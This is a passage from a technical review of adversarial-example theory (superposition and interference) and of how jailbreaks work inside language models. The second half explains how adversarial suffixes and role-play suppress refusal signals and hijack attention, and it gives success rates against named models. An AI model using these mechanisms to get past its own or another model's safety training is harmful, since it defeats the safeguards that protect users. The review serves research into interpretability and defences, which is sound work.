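Column $v_i$ of $W_e$ is the direction for input $i$, and row $w_c$ of $W_d$ is the direction that scores class $c$. After training, the direction that scores a class is nearly the same as the direction for that class's evidence.

To change the answer from class $s$ to class $t$, an attacker wants to raise $z_t - z_s$ as much as possible with a perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $\varepsilon$. The perturbation changes this gap by

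$$(w_t - w_s)^{\top} W_e\, \delta,$$

which is the inner product of $\delta$ with the fixed vector $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product of vectors with given lengths is largest when both point the same way. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta^{*} = \varepsilon\, \frac{W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)}{\lVert W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s) \rVert_2}.$$

Each input $i$ changes in proportion to $v_i^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. If all the class directions were at right angles to each other, the attack would change only the evidence for $s$ and $t$, but when they overlap, it changes the evidence for other classes too.

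If four classes are represented in two dimensions with neighbouring directions at right angles, classes 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, as do classes 2 and 4.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Original evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Original score | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Change made by the attack | −0.055 | +0.055 | +0.055 | −0.055 |
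| Evidence after the attack | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.155 | 0.045 |
| Score after the attack | 0.39 | 0.41 | −0.39 | −0.41 |

The activations are $(x_1 - x_3,\; x_2 - x_4)$, so evidence for class 3 counts against class 1, and evidence for class 4 counts against class 2. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$. The dot products of the four directions with this vector are −1, +1, +1 and −1, which match the signs of the changes in the table.

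Class 1 still has the most evidence, but class 2 now has the highest score. The attack shrinks class 1's lead in evidence by 0.11 and its lead in score by 0.22. The extra 0.11 drop in score comes from classes 3 and 4, which should not affect the choice between 1 and 2. With four dimensions, each score could equal its class's evidence. The attacker could then change the answer only by giving class 2 the most evidence, which would make the new answer correct.

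The packing also causes some errors on ordinary inputs. Evidence of (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0) gives class 1 a score of 0.3 and class 2 a score of 0.4. This reduces accuracy only slightly if such combinations are rare in the data, but an attacker can create them at will.

### Does more packing make small networks easier to attack?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first tested the link in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses a list of features into fewer hidden units and then rebuilds the list. When they made the features sparser, meaning more often zero, the network packed more of them into the same units. As this packing, called superposition, formed, the network's vulnerability to attack rose more than threefold.

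Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment to 100 features and 20 hidden units, training 30 networks at different levels of feature sparsity. They attacked each network with one gradient step, using a perturbation a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions, like classes 1 and 3 above. Making features sparser also changes the test data, which could distort the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make networks trained on sparser features look more robust, because fewer of their outputs are active for an attacker to exploit.

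Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. This reduced the number of features per dimension at each level of sparsity. In the pair of networks they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. But many robust networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. They suspect that some arrangements of features are safer than others, even at the same number of features per dimension.

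Stevinson and colleagues compared their formula with the perturbations that PGD finds in the evidence task. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. This close match provides little evidence about superposition. In a linear network, the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly $W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$, and PGD follows the gradient, so the formula and PGD should nearly agree even without any packing.

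Attacks that don't use the network's own gradients are more informative. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the similarity was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient from small trial changes, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help.

The better evidence comes from experiments in which Stevinson and colleagues varied how tightly the classes were packed. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. They recomputed the right answer after each attack, so an attack counted only if the network's answer was wrong. Each figure in the table is the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

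| | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes also brings the leading classes closer together, which could make errors easier to cause even without interference. But the number of classes can't explain the whole pattern, because accuracy was 11.1 per cent with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2 per cent with ten classes in five dimensions.

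Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change the evidence for that class, as the formula predicts.

### Why would attacks transfer?

The formula depends only on the angles and lengths of the directions. If a second network has the same arrangement but rotated, so that $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, then

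$$(QW_e)^{\top} Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^{\top} Q^{\top} Q\,(w_t - w_s) = W_e^{\top}(w_t - w_s),$$

and the same attack is best for both.

If the arrangement itself differs, the attack can lose all its effect. Suppose a second network swaps the directions of classes 3 and 4, so that class 4 points opposite class 1. Its activations are $(x_1 - x_4,\; x_2 - x_3)$. The attacked evidence from the example gives $(0.545 - 0.045,\; 0.455 - 0.155) = (0.5,\; 0.3)$, the same activations as the original evidence. The two networks have the same classes, dimensions and accuracy on ordinary inputs of this kind, but the attack fools only the first.

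Whether networks end up with the same arrangement depends on the data. Stevinson and colleagues found that features which often occur together tend to get directions that interfere less, since interference between them would cause frequent errors. They trained networks from different random starting weights on three kinds of data:

| Correlations in the data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transferred |
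|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Between pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Across all the classes | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarities are for six classes and the transfer rates for seven, both in two dimensions. When the data determined the arrangement almost completely, nearly every attack transferred. Ilyas and colleagues also attribute transfer to the data, but the mechanism here is different. The data influence where the network places its features, and that placement determines which attacks work.

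### Do attacks on image classifiers follow the same pattern?

An image classifier has many nonlinear layers between the pixels and the class scores. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with a narrow extra layer just before the scores to control the packing there. Their theory predicts that an attack that makes the model classify a truck ($s$) as a car ($t$) will also change the score of every other class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^{\top}(w_t - w_s)$. In one such attack, the perturbation also lowered the evidence for "horse" and raised it for "ship".

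The table compares four widths of the narrow layer on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 2/255. "Match" is the correlation between the predicted side effects and how strongly the perturbation pushed the pixels toward each class. It excludes the source and target classes, where the two would agree automatically. "Overlap" is the average absolute cosine between pairs of class directions.

| Dimensions per class | Match | Overlap | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
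|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the match fell from 0.61 to 0.34 as the layer widened. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer models showed the same trend. The pattern also held without the extra layer. In an ordinary vision transformer, strengthening weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the model effectively used from 29 to 6, and the match rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

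These correlations show that the arrangement of classes shapes an attack's side effects, but not that interference makes the attack succeed. The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt that it does, because accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points when the overlap fell to a fifth of its highest value. Stevinson and colleagues use this column to argue that the narrow layer doesn't make the network fragile simply by reducing its capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images did fall sharply as the layer narrowed. Their argument is sound, but the same figures suggest that packing in the last layer contributes little to the network's vulnerability.

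Interference in earlier layers could still cause the weakness. The experiment left those layers at their usual width. Features there have no labels, which makes their overlap much harder to measure directly. Stevinson and colleagues' preliminary work on CLIP's SAE latents is a step toward measuring that overlap.

The explanation of transfer also needs testing in image models. When Stevinson and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the classes overlapped in similar patterns (correlations between 0.80 and 0.99), and classes that look alike, such as cat and dog, ended up close together. But when they started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs, it classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly and the order of the classes varied from run to run. If shared arrangements in this layer cause transfer, attacks should transfer less well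 between these pretrained models.

### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If interference causes much of the vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should lead it to store features with less overlap. In real networks nobody knows the true features, so researchers have to estimate superposition from SAEs.

Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 5 in straight-line distance, along with an ordinary one. They trained SAEs that could use only 8, 16 or 32 latents at a time to reconstruct a layer's activations. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis reason that an SAE has more features to reconstruct when a layer has more superposition, so smaller errors suggest less superposition. (The layer widths they report, 256 to 2,048 channels, are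 those of a ResNet-50, while a standard ResNet18 has 64 to 512, so it isn't clear exactly which layers they measured.)

Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower the error, but adversarial training could plausibly also leave fewer features active on each image, because it teaches a network to ignore fine detail. An SAE with eight latents would then do better even if the directions overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis scaled the activations to a standard size, which rules out differences in overall strength but not simpler activations.

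They also counted how many latents were active under attack. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, a factor of 2.8, compared with factors of 1.1 to 1.4 in earlier stages. An attack that works through interference should activate many features at once, so the increase is consistent with interference. But an SAE trained on normal images may also use more latents to represent any unusual activation, and they did not test random noise of the same size as a control.

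A one-step gradient attack raised the number of active latents in the last stage by only 2 per cent. One-step attacks often fool undefended networks. If this one did too, an attack can succeed without a large rise in active latents. The jump under PGD may instead reflect how far PGD pushes an image after the label has changed.

#### Evidence that robust networks can use more features

Bereska and colleagues tested the prediction with a different measure. They calculate the share $p_i$ of a layer's total SAE activation that belongs to each latent across many inputs, then convert these shares into a number of "effective features":

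$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

If four latents each have a quarter of the activation, $F$ is 4. If one has 97 per cent and the other three have 1 per cent each, $F$ is about 1.2. Bereska and colleagues say a layer with $N$ neurons is in superposition if $F/N$ exceeds 1. In toy networks where they could check the true level of superposition, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with it.

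Adversarial training didn't always lower $F$. It as much as doubled $F in networks trained to separate two classes, but lowered it by up to 60 per cent in those trained to separate ten. Small networks lost effective features and large ones gained them. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one with too little capacity loses some.

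In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced the number of effective features in the early layers by up to half and increased it in the deep layers by up to four times. When the researchers cut the network's width to a quarter, the increase in the deep layers disappeared.

This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always requires fewer features. It is weaker evidence that robust networks have more *superposition*, because a rise in $F$ leads to superposition only if $F$ exceeds the number of neurons. A layer with 512 channels that went from 100 to 400 effective features would still have enough dimensions to represent them all at right angles. The fourfold figure compares $F$ with its value before adversarial training, so it doesn't show whether $F$ exceeds the number of neurons.

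#### Do the two ResNet-18 results conflict?

The two studies measure different things. One layer might use 1,000 features equally often but only one per image, while another uses 100 features, twenty per image. An SAE limited to eight active latents would reconstruct the first layer better, even though that layer has ten times as many effective features. Adversarial training could therefore lower the reconstruction error and raise $F$ in the same network.

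The tasks also differ, since ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten. On Bereska and colleagues' account, a ResNet-18 should have much less spare capacity on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so adversarial training should reduce its features on ImageNet, which is what Gorton and Lewis infer. A fair test would apply both measures to the same layers of the same networks. Without such a test, the results give no strong reason to reject either study, but they do show that adversarial training alone doesn't prove a network has less superposition.

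### What if neurons are already clean?

The recent case for legible neurons is a separate challenge, because it casts doubt on how much networks pack unrelated features together. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons in Inception v1 that seemed to mix unrelated features. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape that they share.

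Cammarata retrained the model with architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100 per cent. In smaller versions of the new model, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. Under the superposition account, a shortage of neurons should force unrelated features to share them.

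The essay also covers language models. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles", which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Cammarata calls these audits preliminary and says the figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job. Tigges and colleagues also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. (Owen Lewis is an author of both their paper and the 2025 paper on superposition and attacks.)

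Two details of these studies limit what they imply about attacks. The first is that they focus on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model and found that its loss on text rose by only 2.9 per cent. Weak activations matter little on ordinary text, but an attacker can push many of them the same way at once, as in the example with 100 overlapping features.

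The number of active neurons also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

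Second, features can also overlap outside the neurons. In a transformer, each layer reads from and writes to a shared list of activations, the residual stream, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the layers have neurons in total. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this kind of compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, every neuron could have a single clear function, and its output could still overlap with the outputs of unrelated neurons in the residual stream.

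*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how this could happen. Even with a perfect list of features, the network has to pass them through the low-dimensional stream. Two components that never act together on ordinary data can therefore have a strong connection that does nothing useful. An attacker who could activate them together might exploit that connection, though the study is about reading a network's weights, not attacks.

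Language models also have limited dimensions at the final step, where they score every possible next token. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from only 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens' directions must overlap even if each neuron represents a single feature.

A neuron that responds to unrelated features doesn't prove interference either. *Superposition Is Not "Just" Neuron Polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives several ways this can happen without superposition. For example, two features in a two-neuron layer could have the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so neither feature interferes with the other. The number of neurons that respond to only one feature is therefore a poor measure of how much interference an attacker could use.

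Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons write to the residual stream, which is more relevant here. They found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, which weakens the idea that neurons themselves mix features arbitrarily. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons tend to represent related concepts. If attacks worked mostly through interference, we would expect many of the neurons they change to be unrelated to the wrong answer. Applying the same analysis to attacked inputs could test this.

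A different objection is to the derivation itself, which treats each feature as a direction and assumes that effects add up. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer the model toward one task but together steer it toward an unrelated one. Simple addition would predict neither result. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they don't show how often ordinary features behave this way. But they make the interference formula an unreliable guide to large changes in a real language model, even if it works well for small ones.

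### Interference, predictive patterns and bugs

The three accounts overlap. In the four-class example, the attack raises the evidence for both class 2 and class 3, but only the class 2 evidence predicts class 2. A new network trained on many such inputs labelled "class 2" could learn to use that evidence. Gorton and Lewis give a similar explanation for why training on mislabelled images works, saying that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they don't test this interpretation.

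The accounts differ over what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the pattern itself is fragile, so any network that relies on it is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. Their experiment supports this, because a network with enough dimensions had no adversarial examples on an artificial task that a narrower network could also learn.

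Interference also makes it harder to distinguish attacks that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit bugs. Crawford and colleagues count an attack as a bug if it barely affects other networks trained the same way. By that standard, most attacks in the artificial task would probably look like bugs when the data were uncorrelated, since only 5 per cent transferred. When correlations in the data fixed how the features were arranged, 98 per cent transferred, so they would look like attacks on predictive patterns. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so a low transfer rate isn't enough by itself to show that an attack exploits an accident of training.

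These experiments show that superposition is sufficient to create adversarial examples, since it did so in a task with no other apparent source of them. It isn't necessary, because Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model for handwritten 3s and 7s is easy to fool even though it computes only a single score and so has no hidden features to pack. Tsipras and colleagues' classifier, which only averages a hundred weak clues, is also easy to fool. Nakkiran's network for black and white squares became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels.

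Gorton and Lewis think superposition may nevertheless be the main cause in practice. If they are right, making a network more robust would mean giving up some of the capacity it gains by packing features. The evidence from image classifiers doesn't yet support a claim that strong. Gorton and Lewis could change superposition directly only in toy networks, and when Stevinson and colleagues reduced the overlap in the last layer of a vision transformer, its accuracy under attack hardly changed.

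## What changes inside a language model when a jailbreak succeeds?

Researchers can compare runs in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests refuses with runs in which it answers. Most studies of jailbreaks look for a direction in the model's activations that separates the two, then check where a jailbreak prompt falls along it. These studies disagree about what the direction represents and how a successful jailbreak affects it.

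### Finding a direction by subtraction

The usual method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $N$ of harmless ones, and record the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and one token position. Then they subtract the harmless average from the harmful one:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

Suppose a layer has only two units. Three harmful requests give activations of (3, 6), (5, 5) and (4, 4), and three harmless ones give (0, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 0). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is $r = (3, 4)$. Dividing $r$ by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), so a prompt's reading is 0.6 times the first unit's activation plus 0.8 times the second's. The harmful requests have readings from 5.6 to 7.0, and the harmless ones from 0.6 to 2.0. If a jailbreak changes the first harmful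 request's activations from (3, 6) to (3, 0), its reading falls from 6.6 to 1.8, which is in the harmless range.

The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets, such as length or topic. To reduce these differences, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one that kept most of its words. Rewriting cannot separate harm from refusal, because safety-trained models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A direction found this way could therefore represent harm, refusal or a mixture of both.

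### One direction that governs refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues applied the method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones, with little effect on its other abilities.

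They also studied adversarial suffixes, strings of usually meaningless text that an automated search adds to the end of a request. The suffixes kept the refusal direction, the signal that normally leads to a refusal, from building up through the network as usual, even though the prompt still contained the harmful request.

Researchers still use the method on newer models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, but compares prompts that the model refused with prompts that it answered, instead of harmful prompts with harmless ones. A single direction may be too simple an account of refusal, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. Finding a direction that controls refusal also doesn't show what a jailbreak changes. The refusal signal could be weak because the model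 no longer treats the request as harmful, or because the model still does but something stops this from triggering a refusal.

### A weaker signal of harm

Lin, He and colleagues (2024) argued for the first possibility in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*. They took the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt, for 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and reduced them to the two dimensions in which the activations varied most. In the Llama models, the two groups of requests formed separate clusters. The acceptance direction, as Lin and colleagues call it, runs from the centre of the harmful cluster to the centre of the harmless one, so it is a difference of means with the sign reversed.

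They then measured how far jailbreak prompts were from the harmless centre along this line. The table compares an attack that adds a suffix with one that uses a second language model to rewrite the request.

| Model | Original request | Suffix, failed | Suffix, succeeded | Rewrite, failed | Rewrite, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85.0 | 72.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 28.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.1 | 49.3 | 27.9 | 26.7 | 24.5 |
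| Llama 3 8B | 54.4 | 41.7 | 39.4 | 29.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 71.5 | 40.7 | 38.3 | 33.9 | 35.9 |

Within each attack, the successful prompts had usually moved further toward the harmless centre than the failed ones. The exception is the rewriting attack on Gemma, and Lin and colleagues note that Gemma barely separated the two groups in the first place. For the suffix attack, the gap between failed and successful prompts is more than 20 points in both Llama 2 models but only about two in Llama 3.

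On Llama 2 7B, however, rewrites that failed ended up nearer the harmless centre (37.5) than suffix attacks that succeeded (45.5), so no single cut-off on this line separates success from failure for both attacks. One reason may be that rewriting can remove a request's harmful content as well as its harmful appearance, and Lin and colleagues count an off-topic answer as a failure.

One test of whether the movement itself matters compared the suffix attack with a version that also favoured movement along the acceptance direction. This change raised the attack's success rate from 41.0 to 69.4 per cent on Llama 2 7B and from 26.2 to 62.3 per cent on Llama 2 13B. The same change to a different automated attack made little difference on most models and lowered its success rate on Gemma from 59.8 to 46.2 per cent. The suffix result is some evidence that the movement helps cause the jailbreak, though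 a different suffix changes much else in the activations besides their position along that direction.

A broader study by Ball and colleagues, first posted in 2024, covered seven chat models, 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked, they took the activations at the end of the instruction and subtracted those for the plain requests from those for the same requests with the jailbreak. The average difference is a "jailbreak vector". In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, the vectors for different types pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, even though the prompts had little text in common.

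The vectors for different jailbreak types also had similar effects. When Ball and colleagues subtracted one type's vector from a middle layer during successful attacks of other types, the model nearly always refused. Random vectors of the same length had much less effect.

In most models, activations at the end of the instruction were less similar to the harmfulness direction when the prompt contained a jailbreak. If this drop explains why the jailbreaks succeed, a jailbreak vector should no longer restore refusal once its harmfulness component is removed. The table shows the percentage of previously successful attacks that still succeeded after each intervention. The two Llama rows are based on only 37 attacks each.

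| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vector | Jailbreak vector without harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2 | 2.3 | 48.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5 | 2.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3 | 0.1 | 29.6 |
| MPT 7B | 71.4 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80.3 | 0.0 | 58.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.3 | 2.5 | 35.4 |

The harmfulness component accounts for much of the effect in most of these models, but its share varies widely. With the random vector as the baseline, the stripped vector kept a little over a quarter of the effect in Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B, about half in Qwen and nearly all of it in MPT. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering the harm signal is a central mechanism but not the only one.

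The size of the drop in the harm signal also did not predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Jailbreaks that involve poems lowered the signal more than almost any others but worked on only 33 per cent of requests to Vicuna 13B. One role-play jailbreak barely lowered the signal in Qwen but worked on 96 per cent of requests.

### Refusal falls while harm still registers

*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a contrasting 2023 study in which the model still represented the request as harmful in 90 per cent of successful jailbreaks. That study covered only two jailbreak types and one model, Vicuna, so Ball and colleagues set out to extend it.

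Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by looking at two token positions. A chat template adds tokens after the user's words to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Removing these tokens makes models refuse much less often, so the decision to refuse seems to form at these tokens, after the model has read the whole request.

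Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. The informative cases are the model's mistakes, where it answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, because harmfulness and refusal don't coincide in them.

- At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered lay closer to other harmful requests.
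- At the last prompt token, the same requests lay closer to harmless requests that it answered.

Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. The activations thus seemed to follow harm at the first position and refusal at the second.

There is an obvious counterargument, which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also raises. Perhaps the last prompt token represents harm too, and the model answered those requests because it had misjudged them by then. Steering alone can't answer this, because adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. (For the same reason, Ball and colleagues' check that their harmfulness vector can induce refusal doesn't establish that it represents harm.)

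So Zhao and colleagues instead asked the model whether a user's prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" as the answer if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The table shows the pattern of answers they describe.

| Request in question | No change | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (when added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No |

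The top row is weaker evidence than it looks because "No" can begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might produce it however the model judged the request. The bottom row is stronger evidence. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it to a harmful request should make "Certainly" more likely. Instead, the answer changes to "No", as we would expect if the direction mainly promotes words of refusal. The two directions are also nearly unrelated in Llama 2, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

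Zhao and colleagues then measured both signals in successful jailbreaks that used suffixes, persuasion or prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some types of jailbreak. A classifier that used only the harm signal at the last instruction token flagged 75 per cent of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text, flagged 17.8 per cent. So in most of these cases, Qwen2 contained information that the request was harmful but still answered it.

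*HARC* (2026) found the same separation between the harm and refusal directions in five model families, though only in certain layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions diverge most in the late layers. *HARC* describes attacks as suppressing both directions before the model starts its reply, so it doesn't fully support the idea that jailbreaks leave the harm signal unchanged. It hypothesizes that recognition of harm may persist while the model writes its answer, even after refusal has failed.

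### Attention moves away from the request

Neither account explains how a nonsense string at the end of a prompt could lower either signal. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) looked at what attention layers carry to the template tokens just before the answer, because only these layers move information between token positions. They worked mainly on Gemma 2 2B, with 1,200 suffixes and 741 harmful instructions.

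At each layer, attention adds a vector $y$ to the last position before the answer. This vector is a sum of contributions $y_i$, one from each token that the position can attend to. For a group of tokens $T$, such as the request or the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues define a dominance score:

$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in T} y_i,\; y \big\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert_2^2}, \qquad y = \sum_i y_i .$$

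The score measures only the part of a group's contribution that points the same way as the total, so all the groups' scores add up to 1. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0.4, −0.8) and the template (0.6, −0.2), for a total of (4, 0). The suffix then has a score of $3/4 = 0.75$, the request 0.1 and the template 0.15.

In an ordinary harmful prompt, the request contributes substantially. In one example with a successful suffix, the request's contribution began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Across 30 harmful instructions, the optimised suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak.

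A large share could still be a side effect, so Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened in 1,000 successful attacks. Nearly all the attacks failed when they blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens, but blocking attention from the suffix to later parts of the text only occasionally stopped an attack. The suffix might have mattered only because it got the model to begin with an agreeable word, so they repeated the test with an agreeable opening already in place. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60 per cent of the attacks.

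They also patched in the other direction, giving the template tokens in 300 failed attacks the attention outputs from successful attacks on the same instruction. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. This shows that what attention delivers to these few tokens is usually enough for the jailbreak. The suffix's contribution alone may not be enough, because the patch also copies whatever information from the request was present or missing in the successful run's attention outputs.

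Suffixes that work on many different requests tended to contribute more to the last position. Among 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between a suffix's average score for this contribution at layer 20 and the share of instructions it worked on was 0.55 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship held even among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. The correlation is only moderate, though, and the score doesn't measure how that contribution affects later layers.

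If dominance makes the attack work, weakening it should stop the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's text to the template tokens down to a tenth. The method needs no training and no way to detect whether a prompt contains a suffix. AlpacaEval rates answers to everyday instructions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test. All figures are percentages.

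| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a small edit based on the theory stopped most of the attacks and did little harm elsewhere. The edit is less well established as a defence, because the test used about 1,500 prompts with existing suffixes, not suffixes that an attacker had optimised against the edited model.

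*Attention Slipping* (2025) claims more broadly that attention to the unsafe part of the request falls during many kinds of jailbreak and in different models. It also finds that two defences that alter the user's prompt work better the more they restore this attention. This is a correlation between defences, so it is weaker evidence than results from blocking the attention directly.

Attention to a request can fall without any one piece of text dominating. If many parts of a long role-play prompt each draw a little attention, the request receives less even though no group of tokens has an extreme score. The broader claim can therefore hold even though handwritten jailbreaks don't dominate the template tokens as optimised suffixes do.

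### Can all of these accounts be right?

The studies looked in different places and changed different things:

| Study | Token position | Layers | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Last prompt token | Final | The attack prompts |
| Ball and colleagues | End of the instruction | Middle | Activations during jailbreaks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Last instruction token and last prompt token | Across layers | Activations during ordinary requests |
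| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Template tokens | All; link to universality strongest in 18–21 | Attention during jailbreaks |

Lin and colleagues interpret their line as a measure of harmfulness, but they measured it at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues find that activations reflect whether the model refuses. Successful attacks in Lin and colleagues' data may therefore show a fall in the refusal signal, whether or not the harm signal also fell. Ball and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem and repeated their measurements with a harmfulness vector averaged over every token of the instruction. The drop in measured harmfulness remained but was smaller in all the models except MPT.

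These models process text from left to right, so a token's activations don't depend on later tokens. A suffix that follows the request therefore can't change the activations on the request's own words, or any harm signal they carry. If that signal is weak at the end of the full instruction, it has failed to reach that point, as the attention account describes. A role-play story placed before the request, however, can change how the model represents the request from the first word on.

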